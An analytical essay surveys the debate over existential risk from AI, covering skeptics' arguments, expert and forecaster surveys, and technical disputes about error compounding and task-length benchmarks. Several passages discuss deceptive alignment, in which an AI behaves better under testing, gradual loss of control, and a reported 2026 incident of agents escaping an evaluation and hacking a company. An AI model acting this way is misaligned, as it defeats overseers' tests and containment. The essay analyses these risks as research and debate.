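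Some skeptics add that governments already know how to regulate new technologies. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* says that railroads, aviation, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA each needed their own rules, and recommends clear government standards for AI, with independent experts testing the most powerful systems. It also argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, since the same systems that could help someone design a deadly virus could help others develop a vaccine. That depends on whether defenders can work as fast as attackers, which may be hard because a virus spreads by itself and a vaccine has to be distributed.

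The usual reply to Ng and LeCun is that people can fix a failed system only if they survive the failure. Investigators can learn from a plane crash because they were not on board, and other planes can stay on the ground until someone finds the fault. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) writes that every other effort at resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct, and wants an international ban on more powerful systems.

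Skeptics can answer that small failures will come long before a fatal one and teach engineers what they need to know. This is how flight developed. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his design failed. The Korea Times attributes the Wrights' success to constant correction. Ng's method should work if AI fails in small ways first and those failures have the same causes as the large ones.

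This could go wrong in two ways. The first is deceptive alignment, in which an AI system might behave better during a test than it otherwise would. Engineers would then learn less from successful tests of AI than from successful test flights, because an airplane does not fly better when an inspector is on board. The second is that people lose control so gradually that there is never an accident to investigate. The Imagining the Digital Future contributor takes this prospect as seriously as a sudden takeover. LeCun observes that AI improves gradually, which makes a sudden takeover less likely but doesn't rule out a slow one.

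The aviation comparison gives good reason to expect that engineers will fix the faults they can see, provided that companies let them. But the history of airplanes cannot show whether the most dangerous faults in AI systems will be visible in time.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed skeptical position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under their control, and they think doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent.

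Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that AI will probably take decades to transform the economy, which would give institutions time to adapt. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, and both from people and businesses deciding to use those products. Narayanan gives an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the paper. Researchers invent large language models, a company builds a code editor around one, and individuals begin to make simple apps with it. People change how they work to take full advantage of it only later. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, and a better model speeds up only the first. A hospital that gets an excellent diagnostic model still has to test it, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

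Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change the world. A model might be able to manage an investment fund brilliantly, but it has no power over anyone's savings until somebody gives it access to an account. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of ten thousand years ago but vastly more power, because they have tools, knowledge and institutions that their ancestors lacked. Bostrom uses instrumental convergence to argue that capability would lead to power. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent this by limiting AI systems' access and monitoring what they do. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

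This distinction is a valuable correction to the habit of treating a high test score as a measure of danger. Someone who accepts it can expect AI to become far more advanced than it is today and still not fear a takeover. But the distinction is weakest when the capability is gaining access, because an agent good enough at breaking into computers can acquire power that nobody gave it. This is no longer only a theoretical worry. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

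Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, in which they admitted some mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at cyberattacks, because they had given too little weight to how uneven its abilities are. This unevenness fits Pinker's view that intelligence is not one quantity, but it offers little comfort, since a system that does most things badly can still be dangerous at one.

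The admission about development and testing bears on Kapoor and Narayanan's central original argument. Slow adoption protects the public from harms that spread through use, but not from a system that escapes from the company testing it before it has any customers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that cyberattacks have unusual properties that let agents carry them out alone. They treat this as a specific risk that needs specific defenses, and deny that rogue agents are catastrophic in themselves.

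They also think much of their view has survived. They had predicted that small harms would appear well before large ones, and in 2026 agents misbehaved publicly while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The public reacted fiercely, as one would hope if institutions are to correct course. The two now recommend making AI companies liable for what their agents do and investing more in AI control, the security methods that keep agents within bounds. They believe further spending on control will achieve more than further spending on alignment, though they say control is not a solved problem and will keep up with AI only if companies and governments invest enough.

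Critics find even this position too reassuring. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a more serious limitation themselves. They describe what they regard as the median outcome, give no probabilities, and decline to predict what comes after the world they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers. Someone could accept all of this and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, because a median forecast gives little information about the worst tenth of cases. In his 2026 interview with Mounk, Narayanan called existential threats a valid worry and said he was glad that people were studying them, but he disputes the claim that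 they will arrive within months or years.

### A claim that nobody can test

Etzioni and Dietterich complained in Phoenix that Bostrom had no data and proposed no experiments, and skeptics still make this complaint. Ng wrote in December 2025 that AI takeover scenarios rest "less on science than science fiction" (The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, 2025). In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker describes the discussion of existential risk from AI as cut off from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, the history of technology and real AI. He says its participants start from a couple of assumptions and reason abstractly from them, adding one doubtful assumption after another.

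Pinker is right that a story can be improbable as a whole even when every step sounds plausible, and AI 2027 is a very detailed story. If a conclusion needs six assumptions and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 26% chance. If each has a 50% chance, the figure falls below 2%. But even a 26% chance that AI destroys humanity would be alarming, and the total risk could be high even if any one story is unlikely, because AI could destroy humanity in other ways.

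Skeptics also object to the probability estimates. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) quotes with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider existential risk probabilities too unreliable to guide policy, in a July 2024 essay listed in their *At a glance*. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of millions of them. Human extinction has no such record, so nobody can check whether a forecaster who says 20% is well calibrated about it, and nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen.

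People should therefore not rely on the exact figures, but this doesn't show that the risk is small. LeCun's "zero concerns" is an estimate of the same event, and it has no better statistical basis than Alexander's. People concerned about AI would like to assess it the way engineers assess a new kind of reactor before one has ever melted down, by testing its parts and calculating how they could fail together. Skeptics can fairly respond that engineers know the failure rates of a reactor's valves and pumps, while the steps of Bostrom's argument have no known failure rates yet.

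Narayanan and Kapoor say they chose predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they also admit that the dispute is hard to settle from inside either position, since two contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. Interest in their essay surged after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, but they thought that anyone who changed their mind because of one product probably had little evidence to begin with.

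### Which skeptics have changed their views

LeCun and Ng have not changed their positions on the main question. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Forlini describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. Ng has held his position for more than a decade. In 2023, a week after hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, he replied with a letter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* In New Delhi he still called such warnings ridiculous and attributed them largely to business interests, though he acknowledged that there is important engineering work to do.

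In his open letter of September 2026, Pinker conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*. He now takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants independent oversight and legal liability. But in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stands by his claim that most doomsday scenarios are "preposterous", such as the one in which a machine turns human bodies into paper clips.

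Narayanan and Kapoor have revised more of their argument than the other skeptics, and they are now closer to those worried about existential risk on what to do next. They call for urgent technical and political action against loss of control, a risk that in 2025 they expected people to manage without drastic measures. They still don't think the incidents of 2026 were early signs of an existential catastrophe.

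## What surveys show about who believes what

Surveys of AI experts give little support to the idea that computer scientists as a group dismiss existential risk from AI. None of these surveys sampled philosophers at large, so there is much less evidence about their views. The dispute looks like one between professions because Bostrom is a philosopher and many of his best-known critics, such as LeCun, Ng and Etzioni, are computer scientists, but a few prominent people cannot show what their colleagues think.

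Computer scientists disagreed about the danger long before Bostrom wrote his book. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. He asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

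### Etzioni's question

In March 2016, a month after the Phoenix conference, AAAI sent a survey to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. The association elects fellows for sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied. According to AI Impacts, none of them chose the next 10 years, 7.5% (6 people) chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% (54) chose more than 25 years, and 25% (20) chose never.

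Etzioni presented these results in MIT Technology Review as evidence that few experts consider AI a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that he had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken the survey himself and chosen "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that period "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and counted such answers as a lack of concern. Dafoe and Russell replied that by that logic people should also ignore climate change. They added that Bostrom himself thinks expert surveys give too little weight to late dates, and that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of the fellows expect superintelligence eventually.

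Dafoe and Russell are right that a question about timing cannot measure concern. Etzioni's third option also grouped someone who expected superintelligence in 2042 with someone who expected it in 2500. But Dafoe and Russell's own evidence that researchers were worried was thin. They cited Müller and Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Only 29 replied, and more than half of those saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. "Bad" also covers much milder outcomes than existential catastrophe.

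In November 2016, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and that his article had offered some.

The first of Etzioni's periods ended in March 2026, and the fellows were right that superintelligence would not arrive within it. AI did not yet meet Bostrom's definition, which requires it to be far better than the best people in practically every field. Six months later, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* still described superintelligence as theoretical. The fellows' prediction was fairly safe, since Bostrom didn't claim that a breakthrough was near either. The next period will be a harder test, because it runs to March 2041 and only six of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence in that period.

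### Theorists and technical researchers

Müller and Bostrom ran their survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people from four groups and received 170 replies. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", which the questionnaire explained as existential catastrophe.

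| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

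This survey gives the strongest support to the idea that the professions disagree. Müller and Bostrom call the first two groups theoretical and the last two technical, and the theoretical groups considered catastrophe two to four times as likely. But the labels fit poorly, because by Müller and Bostrom's own account, the vast majority of people at the general-intelligence conferences do technical work. They differed from the other groups in believing that the field should return to its original aim of general AI. The philosophy conference attracted many critics of claims about easy progress, and its participants gave a later date and a lower risk than the general-intelligence group. So the most worried group consisted mainly of technical people who were trying to build general AI.

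The results also depend on who chose to reply. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, so these respondents knew who was asking. They supplied 115 of the 170 replies, and the overall figure of 18% for existential catastrophe therefore mostly reflects their views. The last two groups are closer to ordinary AI research, but with only 55 replies between them, a few unusual answers could shift their averages considerably. Even so, people who find the idea absurd would probably give figures lower than 6% or 8%.

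### Thousands of AI authors

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led a much larger series of surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025, reports on the 2023 round. The team wrote to around 20,000 people, and 15% took part (Grace 2025, *FAQ*), giving 2,778 replies from researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. On October 31, 2025, Grace described the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon".

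The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions". The 2022 forecast was 2060, so the date moved 13 years earlier in little more than one year.

Such dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about every occupation instead of every task, and those respondents' answers put the 50% date at 2116, 69 years later than the answers about tasks. The two dates should be close, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Answers to the question about tasks also varied with its format. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for the number of years implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who were given a number of years and asked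 for the probability implied a 50% chance within 34. The shift between 2022 and 2023 is more trustworthy than any of the dates, because Grace and colleagues used the same wordings in both years.

On risk, they first asked everyone to assume that AI able to do every task would exist, and to divide 100% among long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents put it at 10% or more. Each respondent then received one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power:

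- **Any AI cause:** future advances in AI lead to this outcome. The median was 5%, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%.
- **Loss of control:** people's inability to control advanced AI leads to it. The median was 10%, and 51% gave at least 10%.
- **Any AI cause within 100 years:** the median was 5%, and 41% gave at least 10%.

These answers are slightly inconsistent, because respondents gave extinction through loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI by any means, even though the second includes the first. Perhaps people find a danger easier to believe in when the question describes how it would happen. The difference between 5% and 10% therefore doesn't mean much, but in every version of the question, the typical AI researcher did not consider the risk negligible.

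Researchers expected human-level AI sooner in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one, but the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023. Evidently, many researchers can come to expect powerful AI sooner without coming to see it as more dangerous.

Respondents also held views that seem to fall on opposite sides of the dispute. More than half thought the problem Russell describes, in which an advanced system does exactly what people ask for and not what they want, was very important or among the most important in the field. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. Yet 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings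 of AI research. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The median estimate was below 50% for only one of them, taking actions to attain power, which is a step that the philosophers' argument relies on.

### Whether the worried were more likely to reply

The response rate was 15%, so the result could mainly reflect people who already cared about the subject. Grace argues this is unlikely. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Only about 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about them, the median probability of extinction or a similar outcome was also 5%.

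The last result is strong evidence that AI safety enthusiasts do not account for the median. It is weaker evidence that 5% is a considered judgment, since someone who has hardly thought about the question may write 5% to mean "very unlikely". Grace's *FAQ* discusses the worry that some respondents meant a far smaller number. Some may have, but roughly half of the respondents to the three extinction questions gave 10% or more, and they probably did not mean "almost impossible".

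Other surveys of computer scientists have had similarly mixed results. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 survey, 36% of researchers in computational linguistics agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. Optimists may still see a serious risk. In the 2023 round of Grace's survey, almost half of those who considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

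### Does unfamiliarity explain skepticism?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied the beliefs behind these numbers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses, about 10%. Of those who gave their line of work, two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements based on objections AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews.

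The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. They also wanted advanced AI sooner. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

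The clusters are tendencies, and many people fit neither. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Because these figures add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a danger deserves some researchers' attention and that the public hears too much about it.

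Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard the term but knew nothing more about it. Respondents who knew more of the vocabulary were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from not knowing the research on AI safety than from disagreeing with its premises.

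This explanation is plausible for the off switch, since someone who thinks a system can always be turned off may never have heard the argument that a capable system would have reasons to prevent that. But it has several problems as a general explanation of skepticism.

The link between knowing about AI safety concepts and worrying about catastrophic risk is often weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other. Some of that correlation may come from how the sample was recruited. Field recruited most of the safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. These researchers numbered no more than about ten, but they knew the safety terms and were far more worried than anyone else. A group that small can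 produce a correlation across a sample of 111.

It is also unclear whether the knowledge came before the worry, since people who already find AI dangerous have more reason to read about the danger. Similarly, people who know what a rising sign is are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that doesn't mean doubters reject astrology because they know too little about it.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half of Field's respondents agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. About 43% had little or no knowledge of empirical risk minimization, a basic concept in the theory of machine learning, though many of them presumably train models.

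Field's own experiment offers little evidence that unfamiliarity with the subject explains the disagreement. Each respondent read a short passage chosen at random from four, including one by Russell on alignment and a magazine article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Concern rose slightly afterward, but too little to show that the reading had an effect. A few minutes with one passage is a weak test, since people rarely give up a view that quickly. Still, Grace found that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else. Together, the two results suggest that unfamiliarity explains only a small part of the disagreement.

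### Forecasting panels in 2026

Since AI researchers are not necessarily good at predicting the future, some surveys also include superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on world events. In 2022 the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues asked both groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. That gap has little to do with philosophy. A later experiment brought people from the two camps together to look for its causes.

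The experts and superforecasters are much closer on when human-level AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, as well as superforecasters. It defines human-level AI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In April and May 2026, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

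The experts also gave a 25% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2039, assuming that it arrives this century. Multiplying this by the 80% chance that it arrives this century gives a rough overall chance of 20%. In 2016, 7.5% of the AAAI fellows expected superintelligence, a much higher bar, by 2041. Someone who agreed with the median expert could reasonably describe human-level AI as decades away and still want to prepare for the chance that it arrives within 13 years.

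From May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It had respondents consider two scenarios for progress by 2030. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

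| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Respondents thought rapid progress would make catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and about 12 times as likely by 2030. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a tenth of humanity died.

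In this panel's estimates, the size of the risk depends a great deal on how fast AI progresses. That partly supports skeptics who give AI low priority because they expect slow progress, but it also means they should worry more if progress turns out to be fast. The estimates don't measure existential risk, because humanity could recover from the loss of a tenth of its people. They also don't give the overall chance of such a catastrophe, which depends as well on how likely the rapid scenario is.

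Superforecasters thought AI was likely to cause serious harm. They gave a median 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. The panel gave all these answers before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so its members may have changed their minds since.

### People on the unexpected side

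Computer scientists alone hold almost the full range of opinions. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with LeCun, who puts it below 1%. Russell, who wrote a leading textbook on AI, has argued throughout the dispute that the risk deserves concern. LeCun's fellow Turing Award winners Hinton and Bengio have also warned that intelligent machines could endanger civilization.

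Several of the most careful critics of the argument are philosophers, including Thorstad, Agar and Vincent Müller. Müller ran the 2012–13 survey with Bostrom and later criticized the argument with Cannon. They all know the literature well, so unfamiliarity cannot explain their doubts.

In September 2026 the loudest warnings came from people who build AI. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, he wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it could kill everyone within a few years. According to Hindustan Times, he also said that many executives and senior researchers choose more sensible-sounding words in public than in private. Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That is far above the median answer from Grace's respondents, who gave a 5% chance of extinction or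 something comparable within a century.

Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, according to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Among the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey, seniority made little difference. Marks may well be right about his own company, which attracts people who worry about AI, but he and Coxon are giving their impressions of colleagues, not a count. CBS News reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing the most advanced automated AI development. The number is impressive, but someone could sign the letter without believing that extinction is likely.

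The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, was shocked by the warnings but suspected that some of the messaging was "PR and marketing", since Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies do benefit when people believe their products are extraordinarily powerful. That incentive explains a chief executive's warning better than a resignation, and investors may not want to hear that a company's own researchers have no plan for controlling what it is building.

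Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had already called on companies to improve AI models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that this was necessary.

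The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field quotes, distinguishes a philosophy approach to AI safety from an engineering approach. People who take the philosophy approach consider the limit of very advanced systems, using thought experiments that would be implausible with current ones. People who take the engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor but likely to get worse. People in either profession can use either approach, and this distinction describes the dispute better than job titles do.

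By this standard, Amodei argues as an engineer. He says he changed his mind because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but he thinks more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be a disaster but not an existential one.

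Amodei did not think a slowdown made sense in 2023, when people first called for one. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that even an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

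## Whether present methods can exceed human ability

Skeptics have made several testable technical claims about language models. LeCun has argued that these models make too many errors to produce long correct answers, have no model of the world, and cannot cope with physical reality. Others have said that the models can only rearrange their training data. By December 2026, AI's results in mathematics had refuted the claims about long answers and original reasoning. Doubts about AI's physical competence and judgment have held up better, though models are improving at both.

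Present methods start with a model that learns to predict text. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success, and give it tools such as a web browser or a program that checks proofs. LeCun could fairly object that some of these additions go beyond the systems he first criticized.

### The argument that errors compound

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and chooses each one on the basis of those before it. Researchers call such models autoregressive. LeCun argues that every token has some probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. If these errors are independent and the model can never undo one, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is:

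P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun concluded at a New York University seminar that nobody can make autoregressive models factual or controllable, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He based this on a formula that gives each token the same, independent chance of making an answer wrong. If that chance is 1%, 37% of 100-token answers would be correct, but only about 0.004% of 1,000-token answers.

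Making fewer errors would only postpone the problem. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens with a 1% error rate, and about every 700 tokens, roughly a page of text, with a 0.1% rate.

Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its three assumptions: that the error rate is the same throughout, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recalls in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

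The assumption about repair matters most. If a system catches and corrects 95% of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.05% per step, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 0.004% to about 61%. Over 10,000 steps the chance is still below 1%, so correcting a fixed share of errors delays failure but does not prevent it.

A system that can go back and correct its mistakes does better. Miranda proposes an alternative in which a model is either on track or off track and, when off track, has some chance of recovering at each step. If it goes off track at 1% of steps and has a 9% chance per step of getting back, it will be on track about 90% of the time, however long the text is. Miranda argues that if recovery fits the data better, researchers should compare models with and without a checker, and need not abandon autoregressive models.

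The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme test of the formula. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of an irreparable error, the whole proof would have had about a one-in-24-million chance of being correct. But the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after running several independent proof checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Errors do not accumulate because the model can rewrite any step that a checker rejects. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

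Software offers a similar safeguard, because faulty code often fails visibly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and other helpers for eight days, and the resulting system starts up on a laptop.

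LeCun's argument therefore does not establish a general limit on what these systems can produce. It is more persuasive for work where mistakes are hard to recognize, since a system cannot correct an error that neither it nor its tools can detect.

### How long a task AI can complete

The nonprofit METR has measured how AI performance changes with the length of a task. Its method, set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. One way to write the curve is:

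p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. If *b* is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*. The horizon measures task difficulty. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

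Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these approximate METR figures:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew more than a thousandfold in just over three years. If each minute of human work counts as a step in LeCun's formula, the rate of uncorrected errors fell by the same factor. Some of this improvement came from changes in design, such as the introduction of reasoning models (OpenAI's first was o1), which work through a problem at length before they answer. But these models still write one token at a time, which LeCun had identified as the source of the problem.

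METR's results also cast doubt on the idea that failures come from independent slips. If failures did come from independent slips, an agent would have about the same chance of success on every task of a given length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length evidently did not explain which tasks it could do reliably.

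OpenAI's internal figures provide another check on LeCun's formula, under which doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The formula predicts about 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the agents succeeded on 35%. Success falls with task length, but more slowly than it would if errors accumulated uncorrected.

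### How far to trust the time horizons

METR's tasks have become too easy to measure the best models precisely. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Choices in the analysis also affect the estimated horizons. In early 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) accounted for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would make the horizons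 themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Successive doublings of task length do not make tasks harder for AI by equal amounts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The time horizon can double steadily even while growth in the underlying ability speeds up or slows down.

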